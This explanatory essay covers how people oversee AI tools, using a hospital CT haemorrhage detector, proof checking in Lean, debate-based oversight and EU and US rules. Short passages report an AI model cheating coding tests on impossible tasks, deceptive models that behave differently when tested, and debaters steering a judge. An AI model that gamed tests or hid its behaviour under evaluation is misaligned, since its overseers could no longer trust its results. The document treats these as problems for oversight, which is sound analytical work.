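Checking the tool's reading of a CT scan falls somewhere between the two kinds of check. When the tool flags a scan, the radiologist can decide within seconds whether the highlighted region shows blood, but only because they have spent years learning to read scans. When the tool passes a scan, it highlights nothing, so the radiologist can catch a missed bleed only by reading the whole scan, which is as much work as the original task.

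A bounded check also has to be one the system can't game. Programmers often check AI-written code by running tests with known answers, but an AI system may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible.

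### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics has an unusually strong bounded check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Someone first writes down the statement to be proved and defines every term in it. Lean then tests whether each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

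In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about quantum computers posed by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it is correct, because it has a Lean certificate and other experts have gone through it and understood it.

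The certificate guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that this statement is the conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

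f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by only 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Let v be the variance of f across inputs and d the degree of f. The theorem is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. It follows that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs using exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

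The words "however many bits there are" are essential. The influences of all n bits add up to at least 4v, so some bit has an influence of at least 4v/n. A mathematics student can prove this in a few lines, but the bound shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, so it is useless for the question about quantum computers. If someone had mistakenly let the bound depend on n in the formal statement, Lean could have accepted a proof of this much weaker fact, and the certificate would have looked just as impressive.

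Checking the statement requires understanding its definitions, which is much less work than understanding the proof. In this case the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the formal version in Lean, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). This approach can save a great deal of reading. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic models produced in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. No one will read all of them, but the statement and its definitions take up only a tiny fraction.

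Without a certificate, mathematicians have to check a result by following the argument itself, which can take an unlimited amount of work. OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, and only some had Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One proof settled a problem that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years, and she found the proof unclear and full of name-dropping. It did have a certificate, so mathematicians could believe the result while still struggling with the argument.

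People can still draw the wrong conclusions from a correct proof of the right statement. After PSI's announcement, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson objected that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect Shor's algorithm, for example, which factors large numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern. Lean checks only the proof, so it cannot catch this kind of mistake.

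### How a weaker judge can check stronger work

Most work that people give AI systems has no automatic checker like Lean. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can check work that they could not do themselves. One proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

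Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a mathematical version of debate for long computations. One system reports the result of each step, and a second system, the cross-examiner, either accepts the step or objects. At the first objection, the debate stops and the judge checks only the disputed step. The first system loses if it got that step wrong and wins otherwise. If the cross-examiner never objects, the final answer stands. If small errors in single steps cannot change the answer much, a system defending a true claim has a strategy that wins at least two times in three, whatever its opponent does. The judge can therefore check a computation far too long for the judge to carry out.

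One system might argue that a bright spot on a scan is blood and another that it is calcium. If the second points out that the same spot appears on a scan from two years ago, the radiologist can check this by opening the old scan. The method fails if the dispute depends on something the radiologist cannot judge, such as whether a faint shadow is unusual for this make of scanner. Holland and colleagues show that even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters can choose among winning arguments to influence what else the judge learns.

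Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from what specialists can judge reliably. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Suppose an AI system chooses among four diagnoses, and for each patient a randomly chosen specialist is asked whether the diagnosis from their own field is correct. When the specialist says no, that rules out one wrong option. A wrong answer from the AI system then has a one in three chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out. If the system picks the ruled-out option for 10% of patients, it must be wrong about 30% of the time. In general, with K options and a share q of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy is

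(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which here gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The price is that the estimate needs more cases. At 70% accuracy, it takes about 3.9 times as many of these judgements to be as precise as an estimate from known correct answers. Yin and colleagues tested the method on finance and medical questions and found that it could measure the accuracy of language models without an answer key.

The method gives an average, so a doctor cannot use it to check whether the diagnosis for a particular patient is right. It also depends on the specialists being correct when they rule something out. It would save the specialists no work if the tool answered only "bleed" or "no bleed", because ruling out one answer establishes the other.

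Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such methods may fail on the questions where people most need them. They consider AI systems that research the safety of later AI systems. Some of this research is *crisp*, meaning experts can agree on whether it is correct, and some is *fuzzy*, meaning there are no clear criteria for judging it. People can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why splitting up the task may not help.

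Some of the pieces still require judgement. A person may have to decide, for instance, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Somebody also has to put the pieces back together, and the pieces may share a weakness. If ten independent tests each have a one in two chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If the tests all rest on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in two. Checking the tests one at a time would not reveal whether they share such an assumption.

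Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make these problems worse. Training rewards AI systems for work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. They argue for this but do not test it experimentally. Decomposition can still be worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true.

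### Where a good record is not enough

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls the reasons that reliability provides "defeasible", meaning that new information can outweigh or undermine them. This is especially likely in four situations.

Test results may not hold when conditions change. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital that replaces its scanners, starts seeing older patients or installs a new version of the haemorrhage tool can't assume the old figures still apply. To decide whether a change matters, someone has to know what the tool is sensitive to.

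Serious errors may be too rare to show up in a test. If the tool misses a type of fatal bleed that occurs in 1 scan in 10,000, a study of 1,000 scans has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A hospital would need roughly 30,000 scans in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Average accuracy also counts a missed fatal bleed the same as a missed trivial one.

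The correct answer may be unknown. Hospitals often treat the radiologist's final report as the correct answer, but that report can be wrong, and the radiologist may have seen the AI tool's output before writing it. If automation bias leads radiologists to agree with the tool, its measured accuracy will rise without the tool improving. The US algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness had a similar problem, since it looked accurate when checked against spending rather than illness.

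A system may behave differently when people are testing it. A haemorrhage detector is unlikely to do this, although its maker may have tuned it to the test cases. The worry is greater for advanced general-purpose models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has argued that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out a deceptive model.

### A decision rule for the CT tool

A hospital can decide whether a check can take the place of understanding by working through these questions:

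1. What will people do on the strength of the result?
2. Can someone check each result in a way that the system cannot influence, and with less effort than doing the whole task? If so, that person needs to be able to do the check and to know what it confirms. They do not need to understand the system.
3. If not, is there a record from similar cases that is large enough to reveal the errors that matter, with correct answers established independently, for a system with no known tendency to behave differently in tests? If so, the hospital can rely on the record, and someone has to understand the evidence well enough to criticise it.
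4. If the record falls short, can the hospital narrow the use until it is adequate? If not, someone has to understand the system's behaviour, and perhaps its mechanism, or the hospital should not use the system for this purpose.

The answers depend on what the hospital wants the haemorrhage tool to do.

| Use | Available check | Can the check replace understanding of the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the reading list | Radiologists still read every scan, so the hospital can compare flags with final reports and waiting times | Mostly, if someone can judge the comparison |
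| Pointing out suspect regions to a radiologist | The scan itself | Yes for a flag, but a missed bleed requires a full reading |
| Continuing after a change of scanner | None until the hospital has collected new cases | No, because radiologists need to know where the tool is likely to fail |
| Leaving unflagged scans unread | A sample of those scans | Only with a very large sample |

The last use is the most tempting because it would save the most work. The tool in the earlier example catches 92% of bleeds and passes 90% of clear scans. In a hospital where 50 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it would pass 859 of the 1,000, and 4 of those would contain a bleed. If radiologists read a random 100 of the passed scans, they would have about a 63% chance of finding no missed bleeds, and the hospital might conclude that the tool never misses one. They would have to read about 640 to have a 95% chance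 of finding at least one, and many more to estimate how often the tool misses a bleed that could kill. They should also read these scans without knowing that the tool had passed them. If the hospital cannot spare radiologists for these checks, they should keep reading every scan.

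## Which level each oversight role requires

When no check can replace understanding, a hospital has to decide what each role needs to understand. Few people can read a head CT, criticise a validation study and retrain a neural network, so the hospital can't require all three of everyone. One short course for all staff won't be enough either, because the person who overrides a flag and the person who buys the tool have to catch different mistakes.

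### Working out the level from the errors

A hospital can set the requirement for any role in four steps:

1. List the decisions that the person makes.
2. For each decision, list the errors that this person must catch because nobody else will catch them in time.
3. Work out what the person would have to be able to do to catch each error, given the information and time they have.
4. Write down the lowest level of understanding that provides this ability, and the object of that understanding.

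A radiologist who decides whether to accept the haemorrhage tool's output can catch two kinds of error without knowing how many layers the network has. The tool may flag a calcium deposit. To catch this, the radiologist has to judge whether the bright spot on the scan is blood, which requires the evaluation level on the task domain. The tool may also miss a bleed because dense bone left streaks in the image. To know that such a scan needs extra care, the radiologist has to recognise that the tool is likely to misread it, which requires the application level on the system's behaviour.

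The second step keeps the list short. The radiologist doesn't have to notice that the tool has missed slightly more bleeds each month since the spring, because the safety officer has the records and the time to detect the trend. In a hospital without a safety officer, someone else should be responsible for catching that error.

The third step mentions information because overseers need it to apply their understanding. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: signs of trouble must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Training can improve noticing and interpreting. But if the safety officer's dashboard leaves out missed bleeds, a more knowledgeable officer wouldn't see them either, so the hospital needs a better dashboard.

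### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs while they can still be changed, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases, often in weekly or monthly reviews, and can lead to retraining the model or restricting its use. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers check their findings against formal requirements and approved uses, regardless of local doctors' preferences.

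The layers can require very different understanding of the same system. One of the paper's examples is an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose using a glucose sensor. The real-time overseer is usually the person with diabetes, sometimes a parent or school nurse. They must read the glucose trend, compare it with symptoms such as shaking and sweating, and know when to do a finger-prick test or switch the automation off. Lying on the sensor can cause a falsely low reading, so a parent should know to check a low value at night before acting on it.

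Clinicians and the manufacturer's engineers review the pump's records later, every three months in routine care. To work out why someone's glucose keeps rising after meals, they may need to see the algorithm's intermediate steps, such as which safety limit capped a dose. Being able to follow these steps probably wouldn't help a parent notice a blocked pump any sooner.

Someone with roles in two layers needs the higher of the two levels for each object of understanding.

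### Handover, error detection and synergy

The required level also depends on how much the hospital expects its overseers to achieve. Gaube and colleagues name three grades of effective oversight: handover, error detection and synergy.

*Handover* is needed when the CT tool crashes or rejects a scan. The radiologist then reads the scan without the tool, and staff put the reading list in order themselves. They need the skill to do this work unaided, but only recall-level knowledge of when the tool can't be used.

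For *error detection*, expertise in head CTs can be enough if the radiologist reads every scan in full.

For *synergy*, in which the radiologist and the tool together do better than either alone, the radiologist also has to know how the tool's mistakes differ from their own. Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 95% of bleeds and correctly passes 98% of clear scans, while the tool catches 92% and passes 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Among 1,000 scans with 50 bleeds, they will disagree in two ways:

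- The tool flags about 95 scans that the radiologist thinks are clear. About 2 of these show a bleed.
- The radiologist sees a bleed on about 21 scans that the tool passes. About 4 of these show a bleed.

A radiologist who always overrules the tool would miss 2 bleeds that it found and report 17 that don't exist. One who always defers to the tool would do much worse, missing 4 bleeds and reporting 93 that don't exist. To do better than both, the radiologist has to know which disagreements to re-examine. One candidate is a faint finding on a clean scan of a type the tool usually reads well. In practice, the gain would be smaller than these figures suggest, because scans that are hard for the tool are often hard for the radiologist too.

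### The levels for the CT tool

The first table applies the first two steps of the procedure to seven roles. The validator and the executive fit awkwardly into the three layers because much of their work happens before anyone uses the tool on patients.

| Role | Layer | Decision | Errors to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (real-time operator) | Real-time | Whether to accept the output for this patient | False flags, missed bleeds |
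| Senior radiologist (domain reviewer) | Systemic | Whether diagnoses made with the tool hold up, and whether to exclude some patients | Recurring misreadings, colleagues who defer to the tool |
| Clinical safety officer (system monitor) | Systemic | Whether performance has changed, and when to raise the alarm | Gradual loss of accuracy, harm from a new scanner or software version |
| Compliance officer | Compliance | Whether the use matches the law, the approval and the contract | Unapproved uses, unreported incidents, missing records |
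| Independent validator | Mostly before use | Whether the evidence supports the proposed use | Unrepresentative test cases, unreliable answer keys, hidden exclusions |
| Developer | Systemic | Whether to release, recalibrate or retrain | Faulty training data, updates that cause new errors |
| Approving executive | Mostly before use | Whether to deploy the tool, for what purpose and with which staff | A use that goes beyond the evidence, overseers without enough time |

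The second table gives the minimum level for each object of understanding.

| Role | Task domain | System's behaviour | Evidence about the system | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Evaluation | Application | Comprehension | None |
| Senior radiologist | Evaluation | Evaluation | Application | None |
| Clinical safety officer | Comprehension | Application | Application | None |
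| Compliance officer | Recall | Comprehension | Application | None |
| Independent validator | Comprehension | Evaluation | Evaluation | Comprehension |
| Developer | Comprehension | Evaluation | Evaluation | Application |
| Approving executive | Comprehension | Comprehension | Application | None |

These levels are judgements, and a hospital might reasonably change some of them. Gaube and colleagues list the competences that each layer needs but don't grade them. They say real-time oversight of the CT tool requires expertise in reading head CTs, knowledge of the tool's intended use and limits, and the ability to recognise how it fails, all under time pressure.

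The clinician's entry for system behaviour is debatable, because an expert can catch a false flag without knowing anything about the tool. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, expertise only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. A radiologist who knows that the tool does badly on scans taken after surgery has a reason to read those scans before looking at its output. This benefit is plausible but unproven, and in the cover-letter experiment people who knew more about the assistant made more mistakes.

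Clinicians may learn how the network works internally, but they don't have to, because catching the errors on their list doesn't require that knowledge. If a hospital finds an error that a radiologist could catch only by understanding the network, it should change the entry for clinicians.

The safety officer needs to understand more than a dashboard. If the 1,000 scans in the example above are one month's work, the tool will raise about 141 flags that month. If a software update lowers its detection rate from 92% to 80%, it will raise about 135. The monthly total typically varies by about 11 by chance, so the alert rate would look normal while missed bleeds rose from 4 a month to 10.

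An officer at the comprehension level could correctly explain what the alert rate measures and still not predict that it will barely move when the tool starts missing bleeds. An officer at the application level would predict this and ask for a regular comparison with the radiologists' final reports. If the officer also designs the monitoring, they need the evaluation level on evidence.

The compliance officer needs the least knowledge of the task domain. If the tool is approved only for adults and the emergency department starts using it on children, the officer can catch this from patients' ages, without knowing how children's scans differ. However, deciding whether a delayed diagnosis counts as a serious incident takes medical judgement, so the officer needs a clinician to consult. Gaube and colleagues list compliance criteria that lack clinical detail as one of this layer's risks.

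A validator who can't read a head CT can ask radiologists to re-read disputed scans. But they can't delegate knowing which questions to ask, such as whether the final reports are reliable enough to grade the model against. The algorithm that used health spending as a stand-in for illness shows why statistical skill alone isn't enough to identify these questions. The validator also needs a general account of the model's design and training data, because these suggest where to look for weaknesses.

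A developer who understands the mechanism at the application level can change the training data, image processing or alert threshold and predict the effect. The developer need not be able to explain how the network distinguishes blood from calcium. A hospital could require that explanation too, but it would probably have to give up tools based on deep neural networks.

The executive's row may be the most contestable, since it requires less understanding from the person with the most power than from the validator. An executive who had to evaluate every study personally would approve very little, or would claim to have read studies they hadn't. But the executive must do more than comprehend the validator's report. They must also be able to apply its conclusions to new cases. For example, if the report supports using the tool to reorder the reading list, and a department head proposes leaving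 unflagged scans unread, the executive has to notice that the report doesn't support the proposal. They also have to know whether the validator was free to object.

### What the law requires

Laws and official guidance tend to list abilities, or ask for "competence", and leave organisations to decide how much is enough.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following. The right-hand column gives the closest level for each.

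| Article 14(4) | Closest level and object |
|---|---|
| (a) Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Comprehension and application, on the system's behaviour |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Recall, on one's own habits |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension, on the system's behaviour |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Application on the system's behaviour, and often evaluation on the task domain |
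| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | Application, on the stopping procedure |

This is close to the clinician's row for the CT tool. The list does not require overseers to understand the internal mechanism or to judge whether the organisation should use the system. The provider only has to make understanding possible, so it could fulfil its duty even if every overseer ignored the instructions.

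The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has a matching duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support (paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page). The paragraph doesn't set a required level of competence or a test for it. Companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart might show that a radiologist has the authority to override the tool, but not that they would know when to do so.

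Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new dates:

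- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover medical devices, so this is normally the date for a CT tool.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

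The same regulation softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff in developing it, but they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This exception applies only to the literacy duty, so a hospital that appointed an incompetent overseer probably couldn't use it as a defence under Article 26(2).

A US bank's validator needs evaluation-level understanding to provide the "effective challenge" that the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for. The validator also needs independence and influence, which don't come from understanding.

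The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced the revised guidance in April and withdrew the 2011 version. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly, but they plan to ask for information about how banks use them. A bank that uses an AI agent to review loan applications therefore can't learn from this guidance what the agent's validator should understand, even though an agent is probably harder to validate than a credit score.

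The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses clinicians' ability to review a recommendation for a different purpose, to decide which software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must, among other conditions, be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The National Law Review reports that the FDA recommends giving clinicians plain-language information about the software's purpose, its inputs, and how its developers built and validated the algorithm, as well as relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown.

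The FDA's condition is set at the level of evaluating a single recommendation. The software must allow clinicians to review the recommendation, but nobody tests whether they do. The CT tool wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, because software that generates new findings from images remains a medical device (DocNotes, *Clinical Decision Support*, 2026).

The FDA's treatment of time is still useful for setting levels of understanding. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency now treats time-critical use as a reason a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA has not explained when a decision is time-critical. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A radiologist may be able to evaluate a flag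 in five minutes but not in thirty seconds, so a requirement that ignores time may specify an ability that overseers have no time to use.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Setting a level when someone takes on a role doesn't ensure that they will keep it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people gradually lose their understanding of a task when AI does the reasoning for them. They propose a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum understanding that someone in a given role must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. It consists of three capacities:

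- *Verification* is the ability to test an output instead of accepting it because it sounds plausible. A radiologist would look for evidence against a flag, such as the same bright spot on an old scan.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result, including its assumptions and trade-offs, when the system fails or misleads. The radiologist could work out what the scan, symptoms and history suggest without the tool's score.
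- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when to stop and escalate. The radiologist would see that the patient has moved too much for anyone to rely on the scan, and ask for another.

A person needs all three, because strength in one can't make up for lacking another. A radiologist who recognises every unsuitable scan but can't read the suitable ones is unfit to oversee the tool.

The proposed explanation is that people learn a task by working through its intermediate steps, and a system that delivers finished answers removes those steps. As long as the system works well, nobody notices the loss of skill. When something unusual happens, the overseer can no longer work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when an aid is present. For example, a radiologist who is sceptical of the aid may be losing the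 ability to read scans without it, while a colleague who defers to it too readily may still have that ability.

Lin and colleagues argue for the threshold but do not measure it. Their graph of understanding falling as delegation rises is schematic, and they leave future studies to determine which abilities decline under which kinds of assistance. They also expect oversight to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. It could instead get worse gradually, with overseers missing a few more errors each year. A hospital would need a cut-off either way, because it has to decide whether a particular person may oversee the tool. But if the decline is gradual, the hospital would have to set the cut-off by deciding how much risk is acceptable, which an experiment can't determine.

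The paper is also unclear about how much reconstruction it requires. It says that its threshold doesn't require people to reconstruct the full reasoning, or doctors to diagnose without AI. But it recommends drills without AI to test whether overseers can reconstruct the task from first principles. For the CT tool, the weaker requirement might be to explain what would distinguish blood from calcium, and the stronger one might be to read a whole scan without AI. The clinician's role requires the stronger one, because the tool doesn't highlight the bleeds it misses.

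Lin and colleagues argue that people will still need to understand AI as it improves, because fewer failures give them less practice at handling failures, which makes the remaining ones more dangerous. This is a good reason to preserve understanding if those failures are serious and a well-prepared person could catch them. Otherwise, the hospital might prevent more harm by spending the same money on re-reading a larger sample of scans.

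A role might fall below the threshold if, for example, an emergency doctor decides at night whether to act on the tool's output but can't reliably tell blood from calcium. The paper gives three remedies for such cases: redesign the interaction, change the scope of the human role, or reassign responsibility.

- To *redesign*, the hospital could have the doctor record their own reading before they see the tool's, and display any earlier scans alongside the new one.
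- To *re-scope*, it could let the doctor start urgent care after a flag, but not send a patient home because there was none.
- To *reassign*, it could have a radiologist read the scans remotely and make that person the overseer.

Redesign is probably the weakest remedy here, because an earlier scan helps only if one exists and the doctor can interpret it. Lin and colleagues argue that if the hospital does nothing, accountability should move to whoever set up the role. They also warn that prompts meant to make people think can become a ritual if the organisation rewards only speed.

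### Whether a team can understand what no member does

No one person meets the highest requirement in every column of the CT table, so the hospital relies on people who each understand part of the tool. Whether they understand it as a team depends partly on how understanding is defined. If it is a set of abilities, as Speith and colleagues propose, then a team understands the tool to the extent that it can reliably predict, detect and correct the tool's errors, even if no member could do so alone.

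Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager can notice a bad transcript, but sees one applicant at a time. A technician can see that scores for one group have shifted, but may not know why. A compliance officer can judge whether the pattern is unfair, but only after someone reports it. Together they can discover that the system puts non-native speakers at a disadvantage because it transcribes their speech less accurately.

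They can also fail to discover it. The hiring manager may blame the bad transcript on a cheap microphone, and the technician may attribute the shift to a change in applicants, each of which is reasonable given what that person knows. For the team to understand more than its individual members, people have to pass on observations that seem unimportant to them, and somebody has to recognise what those observations mean together. In air traffic control, this is the job of system and safety engineers, who trace the causes of problems that controllers report and turn them into technical specifications for developers.

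Article 14(5) relies on a different safeguard, which is adding people with the same knowledge. If two verifiers each accept 10% of false matches and decide independently, both will accept 1% of them. If the second person copies the first person's decision half of the time, both will accept 5.5%. The requirement to verify separately is therefore essential. Sharing a job can also lead each person to rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds in their hiring example.

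Some faults fall outside any one person's area of responsibility. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider the combined risk of their models, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. Three validators could each approve one model without noticing that all three would fail together if a shared assumption were wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest treating the capacity for oversight as shared among people, documents and routines. They warn that organisations that stop recording the reasons for decisions lose the context they need to challenge an AI system later.

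A committee can spend a week investigating why false flags have increased, but a doctor with a deteriorating patient can't wait for a committee. Clinicians therefore have to meet every requirement in their row of the table individually, or have immediate access to someone who does. People in systemic roles can meet their requirements as a team, provided the hospital tests them together.

A suitable exercise would give each person a different clue to the same fault. The senior radiologist gets three false flags caused by streaks, the safety officer gets a small rise in the alert rate, the hospital's technicians know that a new scanner arrived that month, and the developer knows which scanners the training data came from. None of these facts would justify restricting the tool on its own. The hospital can then see whether anyone combines them and, if so, how many more patients the tool would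 have scanned by then.

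## Teaching overseers and preventing loss of skill

Once a hospital has decided what each overseer must understand, it has to teach this to busy staff, usually in a few hours. Trainers have long disagreed about how to do so. Some want to explain how the equipment works, so that people can cope when it does something unexpected. Others would teach only the steps, since almost everyone can make a phone call without knowing how the network connects it.

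### Which knowledge of a device helps people operate it

Kieras and Bovair tested both views in experiments reported in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1983; published as a journal article in 1984). Forty people learned to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. Half learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for when something inside the panel had failed. The other half learned the same procedures after studying a diagram of what was supposedly inside. According to the diagram, the panel fired a phaser, the weapon in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and a selector switch determined which accumulator fed the phaser.

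People who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. A week later, they chose a correct procedure 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the rote group. The difference in flexibility was larger. Some procedures contained needless steps, which people could skip if they read the indicator lights correctly. After a week, the diagram group took an available shortcut 48% of the time, and the rote group 16%. But the diagram took about 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so it was worth teaching only if the later benefits mattered.

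In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. On their first run through the eight faults, those who knew the diagram needed an average of 9.2 actions per fault and the others needed 23.1. By the last run, after practice, the averages were 8.4 and 8.2 respectively. This suggests that knowing how a device works helps most the first time something goes wrong. Overseers may meet a rare failure only once, so they can't rely on practice to replace that knowledge.

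In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) then examined which part of the diagram had helped. Some of the 30 participants learned how each control was connected to the components, either with the *Star Trek* story or with neutral names like "buffer" and "pulser". Others read about the phaser's imaginary physics, including antimatter and "energon rings", but learned nothing about the controls. A final group received no explanation. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions per situation, with or without the story. Those who had read about the physics needed 17.7, and those who had received no explanation needed 24.3. With groups of five, the difference between these last two results could easily be due to chance.

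Kieras and Bovair argue that knowledge of a mechanism helps if people can use it to infer what to do. Someone who knows that either accumulator can power the phaser can work out that they should switch to the second when the first fails. They couldn't work out which switch to turn from the physics of energon rings.

For the haemorrhage tool, a lecture on the layers of a neural network would probably resemble the lesson on energon rings. The equivalent of the useful diagram would show how a scan moves through the hospital's systems. Suppose the scanner sends its images to a server, the server passes head CTs to the tool, and the tool moves a scan up the reading list if its score is high enough. A radiologist who knows this can infer that an unflagged scan may never have reached the tool. This route lies outside the neural network, so clinicians can learn it without studying how the network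 works.

The same explanation might account for the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, in which people who had learned how an AI assistant worked accepted more of its mistakes. They may not have learned anything that let them infer which suggestions would be ungrammatical.

Useful knowledge can still cause errors. In the first phaser experiment, some people who knew the diagram decided from the lights that the panel could not work, and never pressed the firing button to check. This accounted for 28% of their errors, but only 5% of the rote group's. Both groups also did badly when the phaser itself had failed. Most people switched to the second accumulator, although a light showed that the first was working. They had apparently learned from the earlier faults to try the other accumulator if one failed. Trainers can counter this habit by including cases in which the usual remedy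 is wrong.

Experience with similar equipment can lead people to skip instructions they need. In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985), electronics experts were about a third faster than novices overall. But when they could choose how much of the instructions to read, many tried to operate an unfamiliar laboratory stimulator with almost no help, plugged a lamp into the wrong socket, and then spent a long time trying to make it work. A senior radiologist who has used another company's haemorrhage detector might make the same kind of mistake, so it makes sense to take everyone through a new tool step by step, however experienced they are.

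### Warning people about failures and letting them meet some

The easiest way to teach people that an AI system makes mistakes is to tell them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with letting people experience the mistakes. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the ten faults for the other, and the experimenter made sure that the second group knew about the misses.

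In the session that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had already experienced such failures in training. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from the training.

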